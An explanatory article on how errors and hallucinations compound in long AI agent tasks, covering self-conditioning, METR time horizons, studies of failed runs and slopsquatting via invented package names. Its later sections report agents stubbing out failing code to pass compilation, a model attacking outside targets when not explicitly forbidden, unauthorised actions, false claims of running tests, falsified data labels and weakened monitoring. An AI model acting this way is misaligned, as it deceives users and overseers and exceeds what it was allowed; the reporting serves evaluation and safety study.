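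The experiments don't settle which explanation is right. Gemma 3 models told to write out their steps still self-conditioned, but unlike the Qwen3 models, they had no special training to think and their earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns also helped, although this works only when a task doesn't depend on older information. *LEAD* (2026) reports that separating the reasoning steps from one another improves reliability more than shortening the context does.

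More recent work suggests that thinking does not fully protect models from the effects of earlier mistakes. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in a conversation as if the model had given them earlier, then asked the same question again. On 43 problems about shapes, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. All three did worse, including Gemini, which was allowed to think. On multiple-choice questions, three small open models lost 10% to 42% of their accuracy after one wrong answer and 24% to 62% after five.

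The two effects differ somewhat. A model can copy a wrong answer to the same question, and that answer may also look like a hint. In the running sum, each turn has a new answer, so a model that self-conditions has picked up a tendency to make errors rather than a particular error.

Agents can also get stuck repeating a failed action. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models became more likely to repeat a failed tool call the more often it appeared in their context. When the error message quoted the failed call, as it does by default in many programming tools, the models were roughly twice as likely to repeat it.

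In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and counted the runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These figures are rough and based on judgement. They also don't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones, because an agent that misunderstands a shop's search page would probably misuse it each time even if it forgot its previous attempts.

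### Thousands of steps in one reply

Sinha and colleagues also gave models a whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without thinking or writing out their working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't sum more than six words. Models that could think did far better. The last column of the table gives the step accuracy the formula would require for each result.

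| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's, although their implied step accuracies differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Short tests hide how much such a small difference matters over many steps. The implied accuracies are not measurements, because a model that checks its sums while thinking may make more errors than these figures suggest and fix them before it answers.

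These results date from September 2025, and all four companies have since released stronger models. The team ran only 20 to 50 trials per model to save money, so the small gap between Claude and Grok could easily be due to chance. The task is also artificial, since a model with a calculator could sum any of these lists. A model could in principle learn to add many numbers in parallel instead of step by step, so the team repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without thinking, and thinking helped a great deal here too.

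### Which way the formula is wrong

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be. The compounding formula is at best a starting point, but it is often possible to predict whether its estimate will be too high or too low. If each step is 99% accurate, the formula gives a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. The table shows how that figure changes when each of the formula's assumptions fails on its own.

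| What differs from the formula | Example | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cluster in a few runs | One run in ten has ten errors, the others have none | 90% |
| The model repairs errors | It fixes half of them before they do harm | 61% |
| Some steps don't matter | Only 20 of the 100 steps affect the result | 82% |
| Accuracy falls during the task | It drops steadily from 99% to 97% | 13% |
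| Everything depends on one belief | The belief has an 80% chance of being right, and the other 99 steps are at 99% | 30% |

Clustering helps because further errors make no difference once a task has failed. Self-conditioning is one source of clustering. Suppose a model gets 0.5% of steps wrong until its first error and 5% wrong after that. Over 100 steps, it averages about 98.5% accuracy, from which the formula predicts a 23% chance of success. The real chance of an error-free run is 61%, because the error rate stays at 0.5% until the first error. Self-conditioning therefore does no extra harm in tasks where a single error is fatal, but it does harm where the model could have recovered, because it adds new errors while the model still has to repair the old one.

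Models recover from errors less often when the task is harder for them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that Google's Gemma 2 9B had solved correctly, changed one step of its written reasoning to something false, and made the model continue from there. The final answer was then wrong in 4% of cases for school mathematics, 22% for exam questions and 41% for a set of hard reasoning problems. The difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of change. Altering a number led to a wrong answer about 16 times as often in hard arithmetic as in school mathematics.

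On the school problems, the model usually ignored the false step without comment and continued with the right numbers. Many written steps evidently don't affect the answer. Counting written steps would therefore make an easy problem look much riskier than it is.

These recovery rates probably overstate how often models recover from their own errors. Jia and Mu used only problems that the model could already solve, while natural errors tend to occur where a model is weak. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct errors inserted by the researchers. This skill transferred poorly to the models' own errors, and even when a model detected its own mistake, it often repeated it.

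It is also unclear what to count as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of the actions changed anything outside the agent, one by renaming an account and the other by sending a message to the wrong person. The paper also notes that repeated failures can stretch a task that needs 20 operations to 80. At 99% step accuracy, the formula gives an 82% chance of success for 20 steps but 45% for 80, so counting the steps an agent took instead of the steps the task required makes the task look much harder than it is.

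The last row of the table, where everything depends on one belief, is different because the formula can be wrong in either direction. If a tester measures step accuracy on routine steps, the formula leaves out the chance that the belief is false and gives too high a figure. If the tester instead counts every step that follows from a false belief as a separate error, measured step accuracy is very low and the formula gives too low a figure. In the second case, improving routine accuracy would barely help, while checking the one belief could keep the whole task from failing.

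### When an invented fact becomes a premise

A hallucination early in a task can lead to more errors, because it stays in the model's context and later steps build on it. Researchers call this snowballing.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (May 2023) showed that models will make up false claims to support an earlier answer even when they can tell that the claims are false. The researchers asked GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT three kinds of yes-or-no question, 500 of each: whether a number was prime, whether a US senator had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities.

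The models nearly always started with "yes" or "no" before doing the work needed to find out, and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 stated that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked about each false claim in a new conversation, for instance whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false claims as wrong, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. The models made those claims because they fitted what was already written, not because the models lacked the knowledge.

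Asking the models to think step by step eliminated most wrong answers, because they no longer had to answer before reasoning. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning nearly always contained snowballed claims, because an error in one step led to more in later steps. Both models are very old, and today's reasoning models think before they answer. The experiment is still relevant to agents, which also have to act on early conclusions before they have all the information.

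Snowballing differs when the model doesn't know the truth. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) asked three models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen reasoning model, 200 questions from SimpleQA. They found 111 replies in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue from there, the share of replies with at least one later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

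However, replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well, and the models gave only 2 of the 111 right answers when asked separately. So the correction didn't help the models recall facts that the first error had suppressed, but it may have stopped them from adding false details that fit that error. Any rewrite would probably have produced some of the fall, because the researchers had chosen replies in which the model had built on a false statement. Nearly half of the corrected replies still contained an error, so the first false fact can't have caused all the later ones. Most of the replies came from one small model, ALLaM-2-7B.

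Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how strongly errors cluster in long factual replies. For Qwen3-8B, about 50% of the claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with about 29% of those that followed a supported one, a ratio of 1.71. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the ratio was 1.08. The pattern held when Chakrabarti looked only at replies that contained both kinds of claim. This restriction reduces the influence of hard topics but doesn't remove it, since neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail.

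On one set of questions, the smallest Qwen3 model's rate of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of a reply to about 72% at the end, while the 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 11% to about 28%. The larger model got worse faster in relative terms, but it was still much more accurate at the end than the smaller one was at the start. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that larger models are less reliable, at least in the ordinary sense of the word.

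Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. These follow-on claims were nearly four times as common as first ones, so most false claims came when the model's answers varied less. A confidence check is therefore most likely to catch a run of false claims at the first one, before the model builds on it.

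## Do agents on real tasks fail as the formula predicts?

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but rarely in the pattern the compounding formula predicts. Across collections of different tasks, success falls more slowly with length than it would at a constant failure rate. When researchers lengthen the same task, success can hold steady at first, then collapse. In failed runs, the decisive error often comes early, and the agent keeps working without correcting it.

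### Measuring tasks in human time

Real tasks have no agreed number of steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

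The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and the average of their successful times sets each task's length. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

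chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks difficult enough to take people 12 hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

The newest models are too capable for this set of tasks to measure precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR, where she works, has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would take on them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that her colleague David Rein calls the measurement "extremely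 noisy". In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

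The rate of growth is better established than any single horizon. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the earlier confidence intervals. METR treats the human task times as exact, so ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in those times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

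### What a constant failure rate implies

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that METR's results roughly follow the same law as radioactive decay. On this view, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, which statisticians call a constant hazard. Each agent then has a half-life. One that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps:

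chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

The chance is 80% when *t* is *h* × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32*h*. The 50% horizon should therefore be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every model. METR's estimates from February 2026 give much larger ratios.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model with a constant failure rate | *h* | 0.32*h* | 3.1 |
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 37 s | about 6 |
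| Claude 3 Opus | 4 min | 29 s | about 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 h | 63 min | about 14 |

METR estimates that Opus 4.6 completes 80% of 63-minute tasks and 50% of 14.5-hour tasks. If its failure rate were constant, it would complete only about 5% of the longer tasks. The type of curve METR fits didn't force this result. A steeper curve of the same type would have made the task length at 50% success 3.1 times the length at 80%, as a constant failure rate predicts, instead of about 14 times.

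The exact ratio for Opus 4.6 is not very reliable. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that usually flattens fitted curves and so raises the ratio. The 50% horizon is also very uncertain, but even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is five times the 80% estimate. The ratios for older models, whose horizons are well within the range METR can measure, also differ from the predicted ratio.

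### Why the averages fall too slowly

One reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had had an independent 50% chance of success, about 97% of the tasks would have had mixed results after six attempts. GPT-5's success therefore depended much more on which task it received than on chance errors along the way.

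Human time is also a poor substitute for the number of chances to fail. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed steadily. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, an agent that completed 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute ones. A model can therefore extend its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

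METR's tasks also let agents recover from mistakes. An agent can often run its code, see that it fails and try again, whereas in the formula any error ends the task. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers this leniency a flaw, citing METR's own admission that very few of its tasks punish mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no help in judging whether AI could replace workers. That goes too far, because models still differ widely in how well they do on these tasks. But success would probably fall faster as tasks get longer in work where an agent can't take back a payment or a deleted file.

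### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Data from working researchers show the same slow decline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. If the failure rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

| Month in 2026 | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours | Constant-rate prediction for 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
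| March | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| October | 46% | 35% | 21% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

This variety alone could produce the slow decline. Suppose half of the shorter tasks are easy, with an 80% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 12% chance. The average is 46%. If both kinds follow the formula exactly, doubling the length lowers the chances to 64% and about 1%, for an average of 33%, which is close to the 35% OpenAI observed. The formula could therefore hold for each kind of task but not for the average. Researchers may also give agents only the long tasks that suit them, which would raise the figure for 4–8 hours.

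Naam instead concludes from such data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do at work. In October, OpenAI's agents still succeeded on fewer than 50% of tasks of 2–4 hours, eight months after the release of a model with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. METR itself reports that agents do much worse when someone judges the whole result than they do on automatic tests.

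But the two sets of hours probably don't measure the same thing. METR's hours are for contractors who are new to each task, while OpenAI's estimates are presumably for researchers who know the project. If work that takes an insider three hours would take a newcomer ten, much of the gap disappears, but neither source reports how much longer newcomers take.

### Lengthening the same task

METR and OpenAI compare tasks that differ in more than length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* avoids some of these other differences by building longer versions of the same task. The researchers either insert a necessary extra step, such as checking a file's permissions before writing to it, or join several short tasks into one. They collected over 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

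Success declined slowly or not at all as the first subtasks were added, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few additions on web tasks, and later on operating-system and database tasks. A constant failure rate can't produce this pattern, because it makes the first drop the largest. With a 90% chance of getting each subtask right, success goes from 90% to 81%, 73% and 66% as subtasks are added.

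A late collapse means the failure rate rises as the task gets longer. The paper attributes much of this to poor planning, limited memory and forgotten instructions. In one illustration, an agent filters a shop's listings for new products, then puts a refurbished one in the basket many pages later. Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely, could also cause the failure rate to rise.

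The drop could also have a simpler cause. An extra level can add two or three actions instead of one, and some of the added subtasks may be harder than the original. An agent might then fail because a subtask is difficult, regardless of how long the run is.

### Where failed runs go wrong

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines how failures begin, using Claude to read 95 failed runs from start to finish. Most were attempts at research questions by several agents working together. For each run, Claude recorded the earliest mistake that contributed to the final failure.

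| How the failure began | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Invented fact, result or check | 25 | 26% |
| Observation misread or ignored | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handover, tool, instructions or environment | 20 | 21% |

About a quarter of the failures therefore began with a hallucination or something close to it. For instance, an agent reported a lookup it had never made, or gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real file path. If we add the misread observations, 35 of the 95 runs began with a false belief about the task. The share of inventions varied widely between the two main systems, from 39% in one to 7% in the other.

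*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* groups false assumptions with forgetting and limited memory, and its text gives only a combined figure for the three, 27.5% of failures. That is an upper limit for the false-assumption category, but other categories also contain false beliefs. For example, the paper counts it as an environment failure when an agent overlooks an error message and carries on as if its command had worked.

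Errors also came earlier than a constant error rate would suggest. In the 88 runds for which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports timing, the median first error came 18% of the way through. For an agent that succeeds half the time, a constant error rate would put the median first error in failed runs at about 42%. The median would be as early as 18% only if the agent succeeded on 2% or 3% of its tasks. Part of the difference may arise because an agent often repeats itself after going wrong, which lengthens the run and makes the first error look earlier. But planning and fact-gathering also happen at the start, and a mistake there affects everything after it.

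The agents often had the information they needed to recover. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, no agent mentioned the evidence. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of these, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still approved the list.

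An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error in any run. Typically, the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

These figures don't give a recovery rate, because the sample contains only failed runs and a run that recovered fully would have succeeded. The study does contain signs of recovery. In 11 runs, people had already labelled an earlier mistake than the one Claude chose, and in most of these the agent had repaired that mistake and then failed for another reason. The researchers checked these 11 cases by hand but report no wider human check of Claude's annotations. Among runs with a human label, Claude's choice was within one step of it in 59%.

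The run with 98 actions and only two changes to the outside world isn't part of this sample. In that run, the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It messaged the wrong person, then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A tester who graded those turns one at a time might mark most of them correct, since no reply had come. The agent never checked the one belief the task depended on, that Alex had received the question.

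Some failures are unrelated to the model's accuracy. In 26 of 58 runs in one public collection, a content filter at the model's provider shut down the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. Chen and colleagues also note that the same model completes longer tasks when the surrounding software is better. An agent's measured failure rate therefore depends on both the model and its software.

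### Succeeding every time

An agent with a 50% success rate might complete the same half of its tasks every time, or it might have an even chance on each one. The first agent is much more useful, because its user can learn what to give it. A test of simulated customer service called tau-bench uses a score that separates the two. The score, written pass^*k*, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

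pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *c*. If an agent succeeds in four of six attempts at a task, 6 of the 15 possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so its pass^2 for that task is 40%. The tester then averages the results over tasks.

GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours imply a pass^6 (the chance of succeeding on all six attempts at a task) of about 33%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would score 1.6%, and a perfectly consistent agent that completed half the tasks would score 50%. GPT-5 was therefore fairly consistent on these tasks, though on a third of them a single success was a poor predictor of the next attempt's result.

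The 80% horizon, which requires more reliability, seems to have grown almost as fast as the 50% horizon. METR describes the two trends as very similar. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew roughly 220-fold and the 80% horizon about 100-fold, a difference of about one doubling. Given the uncertainty about Opus 4.6, that difference may not be real.

An agent working at its 80% horizon fails one task in five, which is too many for most unattended work. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extrapolating a 99% horizon from existing estimates is unreliable because the result depends heavily on the assumed curve. From the February estimates for Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate gives about 13 minutes, while METR's fitted curve gives about 9 seconds.

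### Does a low hallucination rate predict success?

Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis's legal test for agents, fails a document for a single material hallucination, just as any error fails a task in the formula. If a document contains 50 important claims and each has a 1% chance of being invented, there is a 61% chance that none are invented. At 0.1% per claim, the chance is 95%. Small differences in how often models invent claims should therefore have a large effect on their scores.

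METR's tracker and the two studies of failed runs don't compare agents' success with their hallucination rates on factual questions, so they don't show whether a model with a low rate makes a better agent. A low rate is clearly not necessary for success on METR's tasks, since GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience yet could complete about half of the software tasks that take people two hours. An agent that invents a command usually gets an error message, but a model gets no feedback when it invents a birthday on a test.

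Stopping the agents from inventing anything would have prevented at most 26% of the 95 failures. The share would probably be lower, because 34 of the failed runs had a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure.

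## What do hallucinations do in long coding tasks?

An invented function usually causes an error as soon as the code runs, so a coding agent sees the mistake and can fix it. Other hallucinations may cause no error. If the agent makes up a package name that an attacker has registered, it can install the attacker's code. Code based on a wrong belief about what the user wants can pass every test, and the user may not check the work if the agent falsely reports that the tests passed.

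| What the agent invents | What can expose it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A function | The compiler, or running the code | Usually within minutes |
| A package | The installer, unless someone has registered the name | At installation, or after an attack |
| A fact about the code or the request | A test that happens to cover it, or a user | Often after release |
| A claim to have done or checked something | Someone who repeats the check | Possibly never |

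### Invented functions

In many languages, the compiler that turns source code into a working program rejects calls to functions that don't exist. Python looks up a function only when the program reaches the line that calls it, so a call to an invented function in a rarely used part of a Python program can go unnoticed for much longer.

HalluHard's coding test did not depend on running the code, but an agent that compiles its own work gets a list of errors to fix.

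*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a very large list of this kind. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 he used agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Probably few were hallucinations, because the agents had also divided the program into about 100 parts that didn't yet fit together. About 64 agents worked through the list and saved their fixes in 1,610 batches. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts this work at about 12 hours. It gives the number of errors as roughly 1,600, which may be a confusion with the number of batches.

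An agent can also remove an error message without fixing the problem. When Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, some agents replaced the functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the work. The compiler then no longer catches the mistake, and only a test can find it. The agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within hours the stubs stopped appearing.

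### Invented packages

A package is a library of code that an installer downloads from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails. But anyone can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews a new user's first upload. An attacker can ask models thousands of programming questions, collect the names they invent and publish malicious packages under those names. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack slopsquatting, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

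In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave the same roughly 40,000 questions to five newer models in April 2026. Half of the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest.

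| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Replies with an invented package | Replies with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per reply, because it declined or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the questions. About 3.1% of its replies that did contain code named an invented package, which puts it between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. As with factual questions, the choice of denominator affects how models compare.

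DeepSeek, the open model, did far better than the open models in the earlier study. Commercial models barely improved, since the best one in that study, GPT-4 Turbo, already had a rate of 3.59%. However, none of the five was among the strongest models of 2026, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, which would make the rates look too low.

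Invented packages are easy to miscount because the name in a Python import statement can differ from the package's name. For example, `import yaml` correctly imports the package PyYAML. Churilov's earlier versions counted many such imports as hallucinations and also relied on outdated lists of packages. Correcting these errors and some smaller ones lowered every model's measured hallucination rate by about a fifth.

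The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov's list of these shared names was accidentally public for about six months, which allowed a test of whether publishing such names attracts attackers. In that time, 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones were registered, about 1% of each group. With groups this small, the test could detect only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more, so it doesn't show that publishing the names is safe.

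At least one of the 25 new packages contained malware, and Churilov didn't inspect most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The danger from any one invented name therefore seems small, but registering names is free, and malware under a name that models suggest often could reach many people.

Checking that a package exists doesn't remove this danger. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave 300 prompts to coding models that run on a user's own computer. Their detector flagged at least one package in 24% of runs. Half of the flagged names, such as `pil` and `faiss`, already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Some of these names are correct in an import statement but wrong in an installation command, so this figure isn't comparable with Churilov's.

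*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes blocking invented package names as the model writes. This could prevent failed installations, but a filter that accepts every registered name would also accept a package that an attacker has registered.

Churilov tested single replies, not agents. An agent that tries to install an unregistered package gets an error and can search for the right one, so it should end up with fewer missing packages. It may be more exposed to wrong packages that are registered, because it can install and run one before anyone reads its name.

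### Wrong beliefs about the code or the request

An agent may also be wrong about the code it is working on or about what the user wants. In an example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, an agent assumed that every table in a database had a column called `created_at` and repeatedly used similar invented names. A database normally rejects a query that uses a column that doesn't exist. Another agent had to list "churned users", meaning customers who had left. The request didn't define the term, so the agent listed everyone who hadn't logged in for 30 days, which wasn't the company's definition. That query ran normally and returned a believable list. A test would reveal the mistake only if its author knew the company's definition.

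The second agent could have asked what "churned" meant. Gaps like this in a request can greatly affect what a model does, as an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to be switched on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. The added wording prevented nearly all of the attacks, so in most of the 60 runs Astra had taken the lack of a ban as permission.

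Astra tried to get the user's permission for certain actions 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Everything outside the model was simulated, and Astra often considered this possibility in its thinking. It might therefore behave more cautiously with real systems, though AISI doesn't assume this.

OpenAI tested a similar problem in simulated office software, with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and files that were easy to confuse. Every task could be completed safely. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of runs. Giving it a policy on when to pause for approval reduced this to 8.0%. For Astra, the rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. Like the reasoning models on AbstentionBench, Sol could evidently identify many of the situations in which it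 should hold back, but it didn't hold back by default.

Such mistakes also become more common over a series of tasks. OpenAI gave Astra either 7 or 12 related tasks in a row, often changing what it was allowed to do without announcing the change. Astra committed a moderate overreach, such as carrying information from one task into another, in 8.6% of the shorter runs and 19.7% of the longer ones. If the risk per task had stayed constant, the rate for the longer runs would have been about 14%. These tests covered office work as well as programming, so they don't show how often coding agents guess what a vague request means.

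### False reports of completed work

A false report removes the user's reason to check the code, though it doesn't damage the code itself. OpenAI measures such reports with coding tasks it chose because they might lead to dishonest replies. It counts misleading statements in the final reply, such as false claims that the model ran a test or is working in the background.

At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra. On a slightly revised version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol made them nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, another of OpenAI's newer models. These ratios don't show how common the statements were, since a fourfold difference could mean rates of 40% and 10% or rates of 0.4% and 0.1%. Even the underlying rates wouldn't apply to ordinary work, because of how OpenAI selected the tasks.

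A simpler test gave models a task that normally requires a web search but made the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in 77.8% of its final replies, compared with 1.6% for Astra. This omission is not necessarily a false statement, but a reader would probably assume that the search had worked. The model could see that it hadn't, so more knowledge of the world would not have fixed the problem.

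OpenAI also tried to estimate how often models misbehave in everyday coding. It had both models write a new final turn for each of 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. A monitoring model flagged minor misbehaviour, such as overstating confidence or success, in 13.6% of Astra's turns and 19.5% of Sol's. These percentages include other minor faults, so the share of turns with an overstated result was probably lower.

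The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The monitor relied on each model's written thinking, which OpenAI reports is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in Astra than in earlier models. In 9.6% of these tasks, Astra also mentioned being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

Asking an agent whether it did the work is a weaker check than rerunning the tests, which doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. In a simulated research task run by the evaluation company Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims.

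### One invented setting from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a photo service try failed uploads up to five times. The service already has some retry code spread across five files. The agent hallucinates a setting called `auto_retry` in the upload library.

In step 3 the agent adds `auto_retry: 5` to a configuration file. In steps 4 to 8 it deletes the old retry code from the five files, because the library now seems to handle retries. In steps 9 to 11 it writes three tests, which replace the real library with a stand-in that accepts any setting and check that the value is 5. In step 12 it updates the documentation, then reports that the service retries failed uploads five times.

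Nine of the ten edits depend on the invented setting. A compiler usually doesn't check the names in a configuration file. Some libraries reject unknown settings, so the service fails the first time the agent starts it. Others ignore them, so the service starts normally and all three tests pass. Only a test that breaks the connection during a real upload would find the mistake.

| Discovery | What exposes the mistake | What the repair takes |
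|---|---|---|
| After step 3 | The library rejects the setting | 1 edit |
| After step 12 | A test breaks the connection | 10 edits, including restoring five files |
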